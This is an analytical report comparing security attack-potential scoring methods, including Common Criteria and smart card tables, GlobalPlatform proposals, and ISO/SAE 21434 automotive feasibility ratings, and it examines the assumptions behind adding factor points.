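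Before publication, the score of the pulse attack on the payment card depends heavily on which scoring table is used. The last row of the following table gives the result under each method, assuming unlimited access and, for the security box, a practice device with test keys.

| The product resists | General table | Smart cards | Security boxes | Separation kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the rated attackers | 0–9 | 0–15 | 0–13.5 | 0–11 |
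| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 | 14–15.5 | 12–17 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 | 16–24.5 | 18–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 | 25–34.5 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more | 35 or more | 30 or more |
| Result for the pulse attack | 20: Moderate | 22: Enhanced-Basic | 23: Enhanced-Basic | 17: Basic |

The same attack description gets three different labels, depending on the table. No evaluator would choose freely among these tables, and the comparison scores an attack on a card with tables written for other products, which use other definitions. Still, it shows that "Moderate" has no fixed meaning in months or money. Readers need to know which table a label came from, and a payment terminal and a smart card with the same label may not be equally hard to attack.

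Separate tables let specialists set the points by attacks they know and revise them as tools get cheaper. According to the FIDO Alliance, however, the only internationally recognised exceptions to the general table are smart cards, security boxes and trusted execution environments (protected areas inside a processor). For anything else, evaluators have to use the general table or adapt one.

These differences suggest that the five factors transfer between technologies more easily than the points and bands do. Someone scoring weight theft could start with the same questions about time, skill, knowledge, access and tools, but would have no reason to expect 20 points, or the label "High", to mean the same for a data centre as for a chip.

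### Objections from GlobalPlatform's attack experts

Evaluators often borrow the smart card table. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) objects that they use it where it was never meant to be used, because there are few other established methods. He chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, which includes developers, laboratories and certification bodies. GlobalPlatform's own guide for connected devices, published five months earlier, also borrows the table, though the scheme reserves the right to amend the table if it proves unsuitable.

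His first objection concerns what an attacker gains. Smart cards often contain keys shared by a whole class of devices, so losing one key is catastrophic. Many newer chips have their own identities and keys, so an attacker who extracts a key has broken only one device. For these chips, a method that made it easy to recover the keys of all the others would be catastrophic. Separate columns help distinguish these cases, but the total does not include how many devices an attacker can reach.

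O'Donoghue also argues that the smart card method concentrates on physical attacks because the software on a card is fairly simple. Connected devices run more complex software, and remote attacks on them are usually of much greater interest. Smart card evaluators can add points for the difficulty of removing a chip's packaging, but this is largely irrelevant to a remote attack, as is the number of samples. He adds that the method barely considers attacks that combine several weaknesses, such as his example with four vulnerabilities.

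A calculation with the smart card table supports the objection about software. Suppose an expert uses an ordinary computer and public information to find a flaw in three months, and anybody can then use the finished attack program remotely in under an hour. Identification scores 11 and exploitation 2, for a total of 13. If the expert had found the flaw in an afternoon, the total would be 9. Both totals are in the lowest band, so the product fails at every level.

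GlobalPlatform's scores for connected devices show a similar pattern. Replaying recorded network traffic scores 7, exploiting a flaw in the update process scores 10, and exploiting a flaw in the signature check at start-up scores 12. An attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells scores 17, mainly because each repetition may take up to a week.

Such low scores can be justified, because a remote attack that anyone can repeat in minutes is dangerous however long the first success took. But a developer who has removed all the easy flaws gets no credit if one difficult flaw remains. Updates can also change how hard an attack is to repeat. O'Donoghue points out that many smart cards are hard to update, whereas developers regularly patch connected devices. After a flaw in a connected device is published, attacks may therefore become easier for a few weeks and then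 impossible on patched devices.

In reply to these problems, O'Donoghue presents three levels of resistance to software attacks.

| Attacks to resist | Attacker's expertise on the target and time | Methods and tools | Weaknesses the attacker could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low expertise, limited time | Basic code analysis, random or altered inputs, public tools | Obvious flaws, such as simple memory errors |
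| Medium | Significant expertise, limited time | Advanced analysis, inputs generated from a model, self-made or adapted tools | Flaws that require a good understanding of the implementation |
| Advanced | High expertise, significant time | Deeper analysis and development of tools | Flaws that require a deep understanding of the implementation |

The proposal separates general skill in software analysis from experience with the type of product. The time needed would depend on how complex the code is and might include reconstructing the design, so that knowledge of the target would no longer need its own points. O'Donoghue also mentions AI agents as a new influence on the time needed. He leaves open whether the rating should include conditions such as local access, special privileges or a victim opening a file.

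These levels suit software analysis better than a count of destroyed chips does, but are much less precise than the smart card table. O'Donoghue gives no points and no number of days for "limited" or "significant" time, so two evaluators could place the same attack at different levels without either breaking a rule. The levels also describe how hard it is to find a flaw and build an attack, with no separate rating for repeating the attack on other devices.

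## How the automotive standard rates attack feasibility

Engineers who analyse a car's headlamps under ISO/SAE 21434 must judge how easily an attacker could switch the headlamps off. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020) work through this example, from a draft of the standard, in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*. They rate the impact of losing the headlamps during a night drive as major for safety and the car's operation, and negligible for money and privacy.

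Engineers rate the feasibility of each attack path after tracing the paths and before determining a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest rating. In its example risk matrix, a threat with major impact has a risk value of 1 if feasibility is very low and 4 if it is high. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, report that companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or higher, so the feasibility rating can determine whether a company acts on a threat.

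Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) point out in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* that the standard fixes the number and names of the feasibility levels but not the method for choosing among them. Annex G gives three examples: a points method, a formula from a scoring system for software flaws, and a lookup by type of access. Companies may use other methods. However, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who assess companies against the standard, consider these three the state of the technology. They think a company that uses a different method needs a better justification than that the three are only recommendations.

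### The points method

The points method adapts the general Common Criteria table and keeps its five factors.

| Factor | Levels and points in Annex G | Change from the general Common Criteria table |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, one month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | Five of the ten levels removed |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | None |
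| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | "Sensitive" and "critical" renamed |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | No level for impossible attacks |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | None |

The remaining levels have the same points as before, and the highest possible total is still 57. The boundaries between the bands are also the same, except that the two lowest bands have become one.

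| Total | Attack potential required (Common Criteria) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

An attack with 22 points requires High attack potential under the Common Criteria, so ISO/SAE 21434 rates its feasibility as low. ISO/SAE 21434 also merges the two lowest Common Criteria bands, so a car maker rates attacks with 9 and 10 points as equally high in feasibility. In a Common Criteria evaluation at AVA_VAN.2, that one-point difference can decide whether a product is certified.

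Annex G's shorter list of time levels makes more difference. It has no levels for two weeks or for two, three, four and five months, so the time score jumps from 4 to 17 points as soon as an attack takes longer than a month. Suppose an expert with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access needs six weeks. The Common Criteria table gives 7 points for the time and 17 in total, which is in the Moderate band. Annex G gives 17 points for the time and 27 in total, so the feasibility is very low. With the Common Criteria points, the feasibility would have been medium.

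### The two methods based on access

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public system for rating the severity of software flaws. One of its components, exploitability, describes how easily an attacker can use a flaw, and Annex G converts this number into a feasibility rating. The formula is

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on the type of access the attacker needs, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges the attacker must already have, and U on whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file. Each is a fixed weight below 1, and a larger weight means an easier attack. If E is 1.05 or less, feasibility is very low.

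For an attacker who has to touch the device, V is 0.20. The largest possible values of C, P and U are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so even the easiest physical attack reaches only

E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91

Every physical attack scores below the 1.05 threshold. A more complex physical attack that still requires no privileges or help from anyone else scores 0.52 and gets the same rating.

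Annex G's simplest method uses the type of access alone.

| Access the attacker needs | Rating by access type alone | Highest possible E in the CVSS method |
|---|---|---|
| Network: from anywhere | High | 3.89 |
| Adjacent: from a nearby or shared network | Medium | 2.84 |
| Local: through the device's own system | Low | 2.52 |
| Physical: by touching the device | Very low | 0.91 |

Both methods are quick, and an analyst can apply them before much of the design is settled. But as Breier and Hou observe, they give a well-protected chip the same rating as an unprotected one if the attacker needs physical access. Suppose a car maker uses the same secret key in every vehicle. The methods rate the feasibility of extracting it as very low, whether anyone with a cable can read it through a debug port that the manufacturer forgot to close or it is inside a chip that a laboratory has tested against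 attack. In the example risk matrix, both cases have a risk value of 2 if the impact is severe and 1 if it is moderate or major.

### One attack with four ratings

The points method can separate these cases, but its result depends heavily on who the analyst thinks is attacking. Breier and Hou drew on published attacks to score four physical attacks on chips without specific countermeasures, and assumed public knowledge throughout. The first attacker has to develop the attack, which later attackers can then repeat.

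| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower in a workshop | Follower without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4: high | 3: high | 7: high | 13: high |
| Disturbing the supply voltage to defeat an access check | 14: medium | 8: high | 12: high | 18: medium |
| Working out a key from power consumption | 14: medium | 8: high | 12: high | 18: medium |
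| Disturbing a software check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27: very low | 11: high | 15: medium | 21: low |

In the electromagnetic attack, a pulse hits the chip while it checks whether new or start-up software is genuine, and makes the chip accept the attacker's software. The first attacker is an expert who needs up to six months to find the right position and timing. This gives 17 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for specialised equipment, a total of 27. A follower has the same expertise and equipment but needs at most a week, so time falls to 1 point and the total to 11.

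The remaining points depend on the attacker's access. Car owners can work on their own vehicles for as long as they like, and an analyst can buy a spare unit, so their access is unlimited and adds no points. Workshop staff have the car for hours or days, which adds 4 points. A stranger who must remove the unit and put it back unnoticed has difficult access, which adds 10.

For major impact, the same chip's risk value ranges from 1 to 4 across the four cases, depending on whether somebody has published the method and whose access the analyst assumes. Either assumption can change the total by more than the width of the medium band, which covers six values, or the low band, which covers five. In Breier and Hou's examples, the points for time and expertise differ by up to 16 between a first attacker and a follower, and access changes the total by up to 10.

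Some of this variation is reasonable, because a follower has an easier task than the first attacker. Smart card evaluators score the two phases separately for that reason. ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate them, so two analysts who agree on every fact can score the same attack at 27 and 11. Its time scale exaggerates the difference. If the first attacker needed two months, the Common Criteria table would give a total of 17 instead of 27.

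The standard suggests using the most feasible attack path, which also partly answers the question. If owners and strangers can cause the same damage, the owner's 11 points determine the rating, but only if the team has considered the owner as an attacker. Breier and Hou note that teams easily overlook owners because the standard rates harm to road users, so an owner who attacks their own car seems out of scope. But an owner who disables a truck's speed limiter can endanger others.

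The levels in this comparison are Breier and Hou's own estimates, and they accept that other analysts might choose different ones. Less extreme values would narrow the range of totals, but the rating would still depend on the assumed attacker.

### Leaving out elapsed time

HEAVENS, short for Healing Vulnerabilities to Enhance Software Security and Safety, is a risk model that several vehicle companies use. It has no points for elapsed time, on the reasoning that the other four factors already imply how long an attack takes. Lautenbach and colleagues revised it to comply with ISO/SAE 21434. In their version, HEAVENS 2.0, each factor gets a value from 0 for the hardest level to 3 for the easiest. With equal weights, the analyst adds the values and divides by the highest possible sum:

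A = (expertise + knowledge + window of opportunity + equipment) / 12

Feasibility is very low if A is below 0.30, low from 0.30, medium from 0.60 and high from 0.80. Because A always lies between 0 and 1, a company can add a factor, such as elapsed time, without changing these thresholds.

HEAVENS 2.0 scores the electromagnetic attack with unlimited access as 1 for expertise, 3 for public knowledge, 3 for access and 2 for specialised equipment. This makes A 9/12, or 0.75, so feasibility is medium for both the first attacker and the follower. With the smallest window of opportunity, A falls to 0.50 and feasibility to low. HEAVENS 2.0 therefore avoids the drop from 27 to 11 points, but its rating does not change when someone publishes the method, unless publication also reduces the expertise, knowledge or equipment required.

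In 2025, Röttgermann and colleagues tested whether companies could use the original HEAVENS model in place of the points method. The original also gives each factor 0 to 3 points, but a higher sum means a harder attack. To compare the two, they set elapsed time, which only the points method scores, to half the combined points of the other four factors. They rated all 256 combinations of the four factors' levels both ways. They reported that the ratings matched in 189 cases and that the HEAVENS rating was one step higher in 55 and one step lower in 12. They concluded that HEAVENS gives comparable results, because only the 12 lower ratings could lead a company to miss a safeguard.

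The reported counts do not follow from the paper's printed conversion, which turns HEAVENS sums of 0 to 3 into a rating of high, 4 to 6 into medium, 7 to 9 into low and 9 or more into very low. With these bands, and half points rounded up, the methods agree in at most 82 of the 256 cases. The exact number depends on whether a sum of 9, which appears in two bands, is rated low or very low. Bands of 0–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7 or more reproduce the reported counts of 189, 55 and 12 exactly. A company that used the printed conversion would get much poorer agreement than the paper reports, including 44 cases where HEAVENS would give medium and the points method very low.

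Even with the narrower bands, the comparison cannot show that elapsed time is unnecessary, because it calculates time from the other four factors. The electromagnetic attack would get 5 points for time whether or not anyone had published the method. The comparison therefore leaves out the cases where elapsed time matters most, when two attackers have the same skill, knowledge, access and equipment but one needs months and the other needs days.

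### Credit only for resistance that someone has shown

Breier and Hou keep elapsed time as a factor but restrict what analysts may assume about it. When a team rates the feasibility of a physical attack as very low, it is claiming that the chip resists the attack. The team usually can't tell this from the system's design, and often nobody has checked. Breier and Hou's method specifies what support such a claim needs before it can affect the rating.

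They distinguish two grades of evidence. Documented evidence is a summary of an evaluation, such as a certification report, that covers the specific function in the configuration the car uses. Demonstrated evidence is test results that the team can review, from hardware and software representative of the production version. A description of the countermeasures is not enough for either grade, because it shows that a protection exists but not how strong it is. For instance, researchers found that a simple error check on a cipher was ineffective against lasers, which typically flip several neighbouring bits at once.

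The evidence required depends on the impact and on how far a successful attack would reach.

| Impact | Effect confined to the attacked unit | Effect reaches other units, or defeats a check on which other protections depend |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Reasoned argument | Reasoned argument |
| Moderate | Reasoned argument | Documented evidence |
| Major or severe | Documented evidence | Demonstrated evidence |

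If someone has published a comparable attack on the same family of components, demonstrated evidence replaces documented evidence. A reasoned argument is always enough if none of the relevant attackers could carry out the step, or if an easier attack with the same consequences would remain possible. The team records the argument and its assumptions so it can reopen the question when the assumptions change.

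Analysts give the chip no credit for resisting the attack until the required evidence exists. They use the points for a follower and assume that the attacker has the widest access of anyone who could cause the damage. Breier and Hou justify rating the follower on the grounds that vehicles can stay on the road for well over a decade while methods and stolen keys spread. Analysts also treat knowledge of the target as public unless they have evidence that an attacker needs protected information and cannot recover it from a spare unit.

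Breier and Hou apply the method to an invented but typical gateway, the computer that connects a car's internal networks. The gateway stores keys unique to each vehicle in a protected part of its chip. Losing them would have a severe impact, but only on one car, so documented evidence is enough. The supplier provides a summary of tests for leaks through power consumption. From this, the team assumes that an expert with specialised equipment would need up to six months, which gives 27 points, very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. Without the summary, the same attack would score 8 points, with high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

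One document therefore moves the rating from one end of the scale to the other. The basis for the rating is clear, and a reviewer can ask to see the document. But somebody still has to translate a laboratory's findings into "up to six months", and the rule gives no method for doing so. A strong chip also gets a poor rating if its maker refuses to share test results. Breier and Hou accept this as a conservative default, which gives car makers a reason to ask their suppliers for evidence.

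The gateway also has an open debug port and a secret shared by all cars of its type. Reading the secret through the port scores 3 points, and the risk value is 4. Under the access-type method, the risk value would have been 1, and the port would probably have stayed open. In the example, the car maker closes the port. It also replaces the shared secret with a scheme that stores no secret in the unit, because showing that the unit resists the remaining attacks on the secret would take two evaluations.

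Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components to see whether their rules would have required evidence. All ten attacks required physical access, so the two access-based methods would have rated the feasibility of each as very low. Yet researchers had carried them all out, and in eight of them the attacker obtained something shared across vehicles or defeated a check that other protections depended on. If the attacks had at least major impact, the rules would have required demonstrated evidence for those eight and documented evidence for the other two. The sample contains only successful attacks, so it cannot show how often the rules would require expensive tests of components that are already secure. Breier and Hou also have not tested whether different analysts who follow the rules reach the same ratings.

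### Assurance levels and targets for suppliers

Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 has a separate scale for how thoroughly engineers should work on a component. Its cybersecurity assurance levels run from CAL1 to CAL4, and in the annex's example the level depends on the impact and the type of access. If an attack requires physical access, the level is the lowest available for that impact, which is CAL1 for moderate or major impact and CAL2 for severe impact. A component with an untested weakness to physical attack may therefore get both a very low feasibility rating and the least thorough testing, which makes people less likely to discover that the rating is wrong.

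A supplementary document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, develops these levels further. Lightman, who co-chairs the project, explains in *Overview of PAS 8475* (2025) that the draft reduces the four levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. The levels differ in which activities engineers carry out, how deep and formal that work is, and how independent the reviewers are. The level is meant to be based on stable facts rather than on the risk, which can change during development.

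In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2026) proposes using the levels to decide who assesses a component's security. At CAL1 no assessment would be necessary. At CAL2 the assessor would have to come from outside the team that did the work, and at CAL3 from outside its department. The CAL3 assessor could still work for the manufacturer, unlike the laboratory in a Common Criteria evaluation. Wooderson notes that people in the industry often call independent evaluation slow, expensive and hard to apply to so many different components.

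PAS 8475 also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack path should have once the safeguards are in place. Lightman gives the example of a car maker that buys a component for use behind a secure gateway. The car maker tells the supplier that attacks through the component's communication link must have no more than medium feasibility once the safeguards are in place. The supplier can choose the safeguards, and the car maker does not have to reveal the rest of its design. A Common Criteria security target similarly specifies the attack potential a product must resist. Targeted attack feasibility appears only in an informative annex, so suppliers and car makers do not have to use it.

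The document is late. Work on it began in November 2022, and in December 2025 Wooderson still expected publication in the first quarter of 2026 (*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*). The German standards institute DIN lists the ISO/SAE text as a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou describe it as under publication.

Such a target is only clear if the contract also specifies the attacker. Suppose a car maker requires low feasibility for the electromagnetic attack. A supplier who assumes a stranger without permission calculates 21 points and meets the target with an unprotected chip. If the car maker meant the vehicle's owner, the same chip scores 11 and misses the target by two levels. Breier and Hou suggest combining the target with their evidence requirements, so that the contract also states whether the supplier may document the chip's resistance or must demonstrate it.

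## What adding the points assumes

An analyst who gives an attack 21 points has turned descriptions of five factors into numbers and added them. The total is meaningful only if each factor's levels run from easier to harder and the gaps between their points reflect real differences in difficulty. Each level must also add the same amount of difficulty regardless of the other factors' levels, and an easy level on one factor must be able to offset a hard level on another.

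### Order and distance

The safest of these assumptions is that the levels are in the right order. An expert can do anything a proficient attacker can, and a month's work is harder to sustain than a day's. The order can be wrong for equipment. A €300,000 microscope may be easier to get than a cheaper tool if a university rents it out by the hour, so ENISA lets evaluators reconsider the "bespoke" label for equipment that attackers can rent. Levels of knowledge are in the right order only if the developer guards its secrets as closely as it says, and ENISA requires a site audit to confirm this for sensitive and critical information.

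An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because the winner may be a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal gaps between numbers also represent equal differences in what is measured. Adding points from several factors requires interval scales with a common unit, so that a point for time represents as much difficulty as a point for equipment.

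Two tables can put the levels of every factor in the same order and still rank attacks differently. Suppose one attack takes a proficient person three and a half months with public information and standard equipment. Another takes an expert five days with a document available under a non-disclosure agreement and specialised equipment. The first attack is harder in the general Common Criteria table, with 13 + 3 = 16 points against 1 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 14. The second is harder in the identification column for smart cards, with 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 12 points against 5 + 2 + 1 = 8.

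Each table therefore sets how much of one factor counts the same as a given amount of another. In the general table, each extra month between one and four months adds 3 points, as does needing an expert instead of a proficient attacker, or restricted instead of public information. The table treats these as equal increases in difficulty, but the Common Criteria methodology gives no evidence that they are.

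Cox (2008) makes a similar objection to another kind of risk score in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which examines tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. He argues that such a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rank the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a company calls a probability "high" above 50% and a loss "high" above $1 million. A 49% chance of losing $990,000 is then low on both scales, while a 51% chance of losing $100,000 is high on one. The matrix gives the second risk priority, although the expected loss from the first is more than nine times as large.

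*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises risk analyst Douglas Hubbard's warning that many standards endorse scoring methods despite their flaws. The post adds that the scores and weights can be highly subjective. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, Jones makes the more basic point that cybersecurity "scores" are almost always ordinal. He has an interest in the argument because he created FAIR, a competing method that expresses risk in quantities, but he is right to distinguish ordinal scores from quantities.

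Cox's objection concerns matrices rather than sums, but dividing a total into bands also discards information. Under ISO/SAE 21434, attacks with 0 and 13 points both have high feasibility, while an attack with 14 points has medium feasibility.

### Trading one factor for another

Suppose an attack takes one expert three months and earns no points for the other factors. It scores 6 + 10 = 16 in the general table, which is in the Moderate band. Ten experts dividing the work might finish in nine days. If they all work in the same field, they still count as one expert, so the score falls to 6 + 2 = 8, in the Basic band. The attack takes the same amount of labour, and hiring ten experts is presumably harder than hiring one.

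The Common Criteria require evaluators to use the easiest combination of factors, which in principle deals with such substitution. But the evaluator has to decide how large a team to assume, and the table assigns no points for team size.

Adding the factors can also count the same obstacle twice. Some attacks on chips need a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rewire circuits. A high-end machine counts as bespoke equipment, and ENISA normally expects an expert to operate it. In the general table, bespoke equipment adds 7 points and an expert adds 6, for a total of 13. But ENISA notes that an attacker may hire the operator together with the machine, in which case a single payment overcomes both obstacles.

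The assumption that ease on one factor makes up for difficulty on another fails most clearly when an attack needs a secret. Suppose a product has a hidden maintenance command, a random string of 40 characters that only two developers know. An attacker who has the string needs no skill, time or special tools, so the attack scores 11 points, all for critical knowledge. Three months of work by a layman scores about the same, but no amount of time will produce the string. A total of 11 therefore misstates the difficulty both for an attacker who bribes a developer and succeeds the same day, and for one who cannot reach either developer and fails.

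The Common Criteria tables have some exceptions for such cases, including the levels for impossible and "not practical" attacks. ENISA also says an attack requiring bespoke equipment should get at least a Moderate rating. Suppose an expert needs bespoke equipment for a few days, after which a proficient attacker can repeat the attack within a day using standard tools. The smart card total is 12 + 7 = 19, which would normally be Basic, but ENISA's rule raises the rating two bands to Moderate.

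The automotive table has no such exception. In the version that *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) reproduces, "difficult" and "none" share one level worth 10 points. An attack that is impossible in the available time but easy in every other respect would therefore total 10 points and be rated as high feasibility.

### The jump after one month

In the automotive table, the score for elapsed time rises from 4 to 17 points after one month. That 13-point increase is larger than the medium and low feasibility bands combined. The next table shows how the feasibility rating changes when an estimate goes from 30 days to 32. The last column shows how many of the 256 possible combinations of levels for the other four factors fall in each row.

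| Points for the other four factors | Feasibility at 30 days | Feasibility at 32 days | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | High | Medium | 2 |
| 3–7 | High | Low | 17 |
| 8–9 | High | Very low | 9 |
| 10–15 | Medium | Very low | 65 |
| 16–20 | Low | Very low | 67 |
| 21 or more | Very low | Very low | 96 |

All 160 ratings that can fall do so, 91 of them by at least two levels. With the 7 points that the general Common Criteria table gives for up to two months, only 93 ratings would fall, none by more than one level. Some of the 256 combinations are unrealistic, but an analyst can rarely estimate a month of research to within two days.

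The jump can also reverse the order of two attacks. An attack that takes a layman 32 days with public information and standard equipment scores 17, which is medium feasibility. An attack that takes an expert 29 days and requires a document available under a non-disclosure agreement scores 13, which is high feasibility. The general table would give them 7 and 13 points, so the expert's attack would rank as harder.

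### Points as a convention

Supporters of the method can reply that the points were never meant as measurements. Doctors judge a newborn's condition with the Apgar score, which adds ratings of 0 to 2 for five signs such as heartbeat and breathing. The total helps them decide which babies need attention, even though nobody claims that a point for skin colour equals a point for heartbeat. Attack potential could work the same way if specialists choose points and bands that give familiar attacks the right ratings.

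The Common Criteria methodology calls its table a guide and says the approach cannot cover every circumstance but should give a better indication of resistance to attack. In smart card evaluations, ENISA requires the laboratory to justify the values it assigns, and the developer can challenge them. If the two cannot agree, the certification body decides.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the points are not on an interval scale, as long as people use them only to sort attacks. It doesn't justify calling an attack with 20 points twice as hard as one with 10. The answer also depends on checking the bands against known cases. Researchers can compare Apgar scores with what later happens to the babies. For risk matrices, Cox observes that little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Smart card specialists have a long series of laboratory attacks to compare, but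 there is no similar collection of model weight thefts to calibrate the points.

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) tries to recalibrate automotive ratings. It argues that fixed weights suit office IT better than engine computers, whose owners have unlimited time and access. It says the weights are impossible to tune, but this overstates the problem, because Annex G only gives examples. The method uses the popularity of related Twitter posts to adjust the weights for attacks that owners carry out or approve. For reprogramming engine computers, the full set of posts pointed to physical attacks, but recent posts pointed to attacks through the car's diagnostic port. The adjustment can show which attacks are popular, but it does not measure effort, because popularity also depends on what owners gain.

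### Attacks with several steps

Many attacks combine several weaknesses, so evaluators need a rule for scoring the whole chain. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the evaluator adds the time for all the steps but takes only the highest level of expertise and knowledge. ENISA likewise has evaluators score the entire path instead of each step. Scoring expertise and equipment once makes sense because an attacker can reuse a hired expert or an oscilloscope. The tables also have extra levels for multiple experts and multiple pieces of bespoke equipment, but none for multiple secrets. An attack that needs two critical secrets from different people therefore gets the same points for knowledge as an attack that needs one.

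Unger and colleagues instead add each factor's points across the steps, up to that factor's maximum. In their example of an attack on a Unix computer, a combination of steps totals 22 points under the automotive table, so its feasibility is low. This rule gives long chains higher totals, but it counts a reusable resource again for each step that uses it. If the same expert carries out two steps, expertise scores the maximum of 8 points, as if the attack needed experts in different fields. The rule can also undercount time. Two steps of three weeks each score 4 + 4 = 8 points, although the automotive table gives 17 points for six weeks.

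An evaluator could also score each step of an attack separately and use the score of the hardest one. The whole attack is at least as hard as that step if the steps do not help each other. However, one weakness can make another easier to exploit, so the evaluator has to score each step assuming the attacker has already completed the previous ones.

O'Donoghue describes a published attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that illustrates the problem. The attacker had to find and exploit four vulnerabilities. O'Donoghue puts each at 6 to 8 points for identification, assuming one expert, one device, standard equipment and up to a week or a month of work. In the current smart card table, those levels come to 8 points for a week and 9 for a month. The score for the chain depends on the rule:

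| Rule for the chain | Identification points |
|---|---|
| Score each vulnerability alone and take the highest | 8 or 9 |
| Add the times and take the highest level of each other factor | 9 or 11 |
| Add every factor across the steps, up to its maximum | 17 |
| Add the four separate totals | 32 to 36 |

Under ENISA's rule, which adds only the times, a chain of four vulnerabilities scores 1 or 2 points more than one of them alone. If anyone can then run the finished attack program in less than an hour, exploitation adds 2 points and the chain is still in the lowest band. Yet according to O'Donoghue, successful remote attacks on these protected areas are rare, and almost all combine several vulnerabilities. Most vulnerabilities that attackers find are useless, so the search takes longer than the successful steps alone. Counting the failed attempts could raise elapsed time to more than four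 months, but identification would still score only 12.

Adding the four totals has the opposite fault, because it counts the expert four times and puts the same chain in the High band. The rules give different results because the points do not determine how to combine steps. Anyone who publishes a score for a chain therefore has to state which rule they used.

### Alternative paths

Alternative paths need a different rule. The attacker has to complete only one, so the rating should be that of the easiest path. If one path into a system scores 8 and another scores 24, the average of 16 would mean medium feasibility in the automotive table, but the attacker can take the first path, whose feasibility is high. Adding a third, very difficult path would raise the average without making the system safer. The rating should change only when the defender blocks the easiest path or someone finds an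 easier one.

The analyst has to score a whole attack path rather than combine the easiest level of each factor from different paths. If one path takes an expert a day and another takes a layman six months, combining the easiest levels would describe an attack that takes a layman a day, and no such path exists.

Rating a system by its easiest attack path can make the rating too low when the scores are uncertain. If an analyst scores 30 paths and some of the estimates are too low, the lowest score is likely to be one of those underestimates. The rule also doesn't account for the number of paths. A system with ten paths at 15 points gets the same rating as a system with one, although an attacker who fails on the first path has nine others to try.

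### Comparing profiles instead of totals

Attacks can be compared without adding any points. Breier and Hou describe each attack path *P* by a profile of its five levels:

v(*P*) = (time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity, equipment)

One path dominates another if it is no harder on any of the five factors and can cause at least the same damage. This relation depends only on the order of the levels, not on their points. Any rating method that never treats a harder level as easier must rate the dominating path at least as feasible as the other.

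The following table compares three ways to get the shared secret in the hypothetical car gateway. Two extract it from a spare unit, and the third steals it through the debug port of somebody else's car.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window of opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open debug port, spare unit | Up to one day: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Public: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Standard: 0 | 3 |
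| Voltage disturbance, spare unit | Up to one week: 1 | Proficient: 3 | Public: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Specialised: 4 | 8 |
| Open debug port, someone else's car | Up to one day: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Public: 0 | Difficult: 10 | Standard: 0 | 13 |

On a spare unit, attacking through the debug port is easier than disturbing the voltage, because it takes less time, needs simpler equipment and is no harder on the other factors. An analyst can conclude this without deciding how many points to assign to a week of work or to an oscilloscope.

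The debug port attack in someone else's car is easier than the voltage disturbance on a spare unit in time and equipment, but harder in access, so neither attack dominates the other. The voltage disturbance totals 8 points and the port attack 13, so the voltage disturbance is rated easier, but only because difficult access is worth 10 points. If difficult access were worth 4, the port attack would total 7 and be rated easier.

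Breier and Hou use dominance to decide which attacks to deal with first. There is little reason to pay for tests of a chip's resistance to voltage disturbances while anyone can read the same secret through an open port. Once the manufacturer closes the port, the voltage disturbance may become the easiest remaining path, and the team has to consider it again. In other cases the easier path will remain. For example, an attacker who can reach a control unit's network connection can block its messages by flooding the network, so a laboratory attack that only makes the unit restart gives the attacker nothing more.

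The disadvantage of dominance is that it cannot rank most pairs of profiles. The automotive table allows 1,280 profiles, and only about 18% of the possible pairs contain one that is at least as hard as the other on every factor. The share may be higher among real attacks, because difficult ones often need more time, skill and equipment together. But a company with a limited budget still has to prioritize among attacks that dominance cannot rank, and the exchange rates in a points table give it one way to do so. If it publishes the profile beside the total, readers who disagree with those rates can apply their own.

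The Common Criteria methodology already allows attacks to be compared with attacker profiles. A security target can describe the expected attackers by their level on individual factors, for example as experts with specialised equipment. An attack that requires bespoke equipment is then beyond them, even if it takes only a day and its total score is low.

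## Whether different raters reach the same score

An analyst chooses five levels to produce an attack potential score, and two analysts may choose differently. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how often they do. Breier and Hou, who proposed the evidence rules for physical attacks on cars, leave a study with independent teams to future work. The available evidence comes from reports from practice and experiments with related scoring systems.

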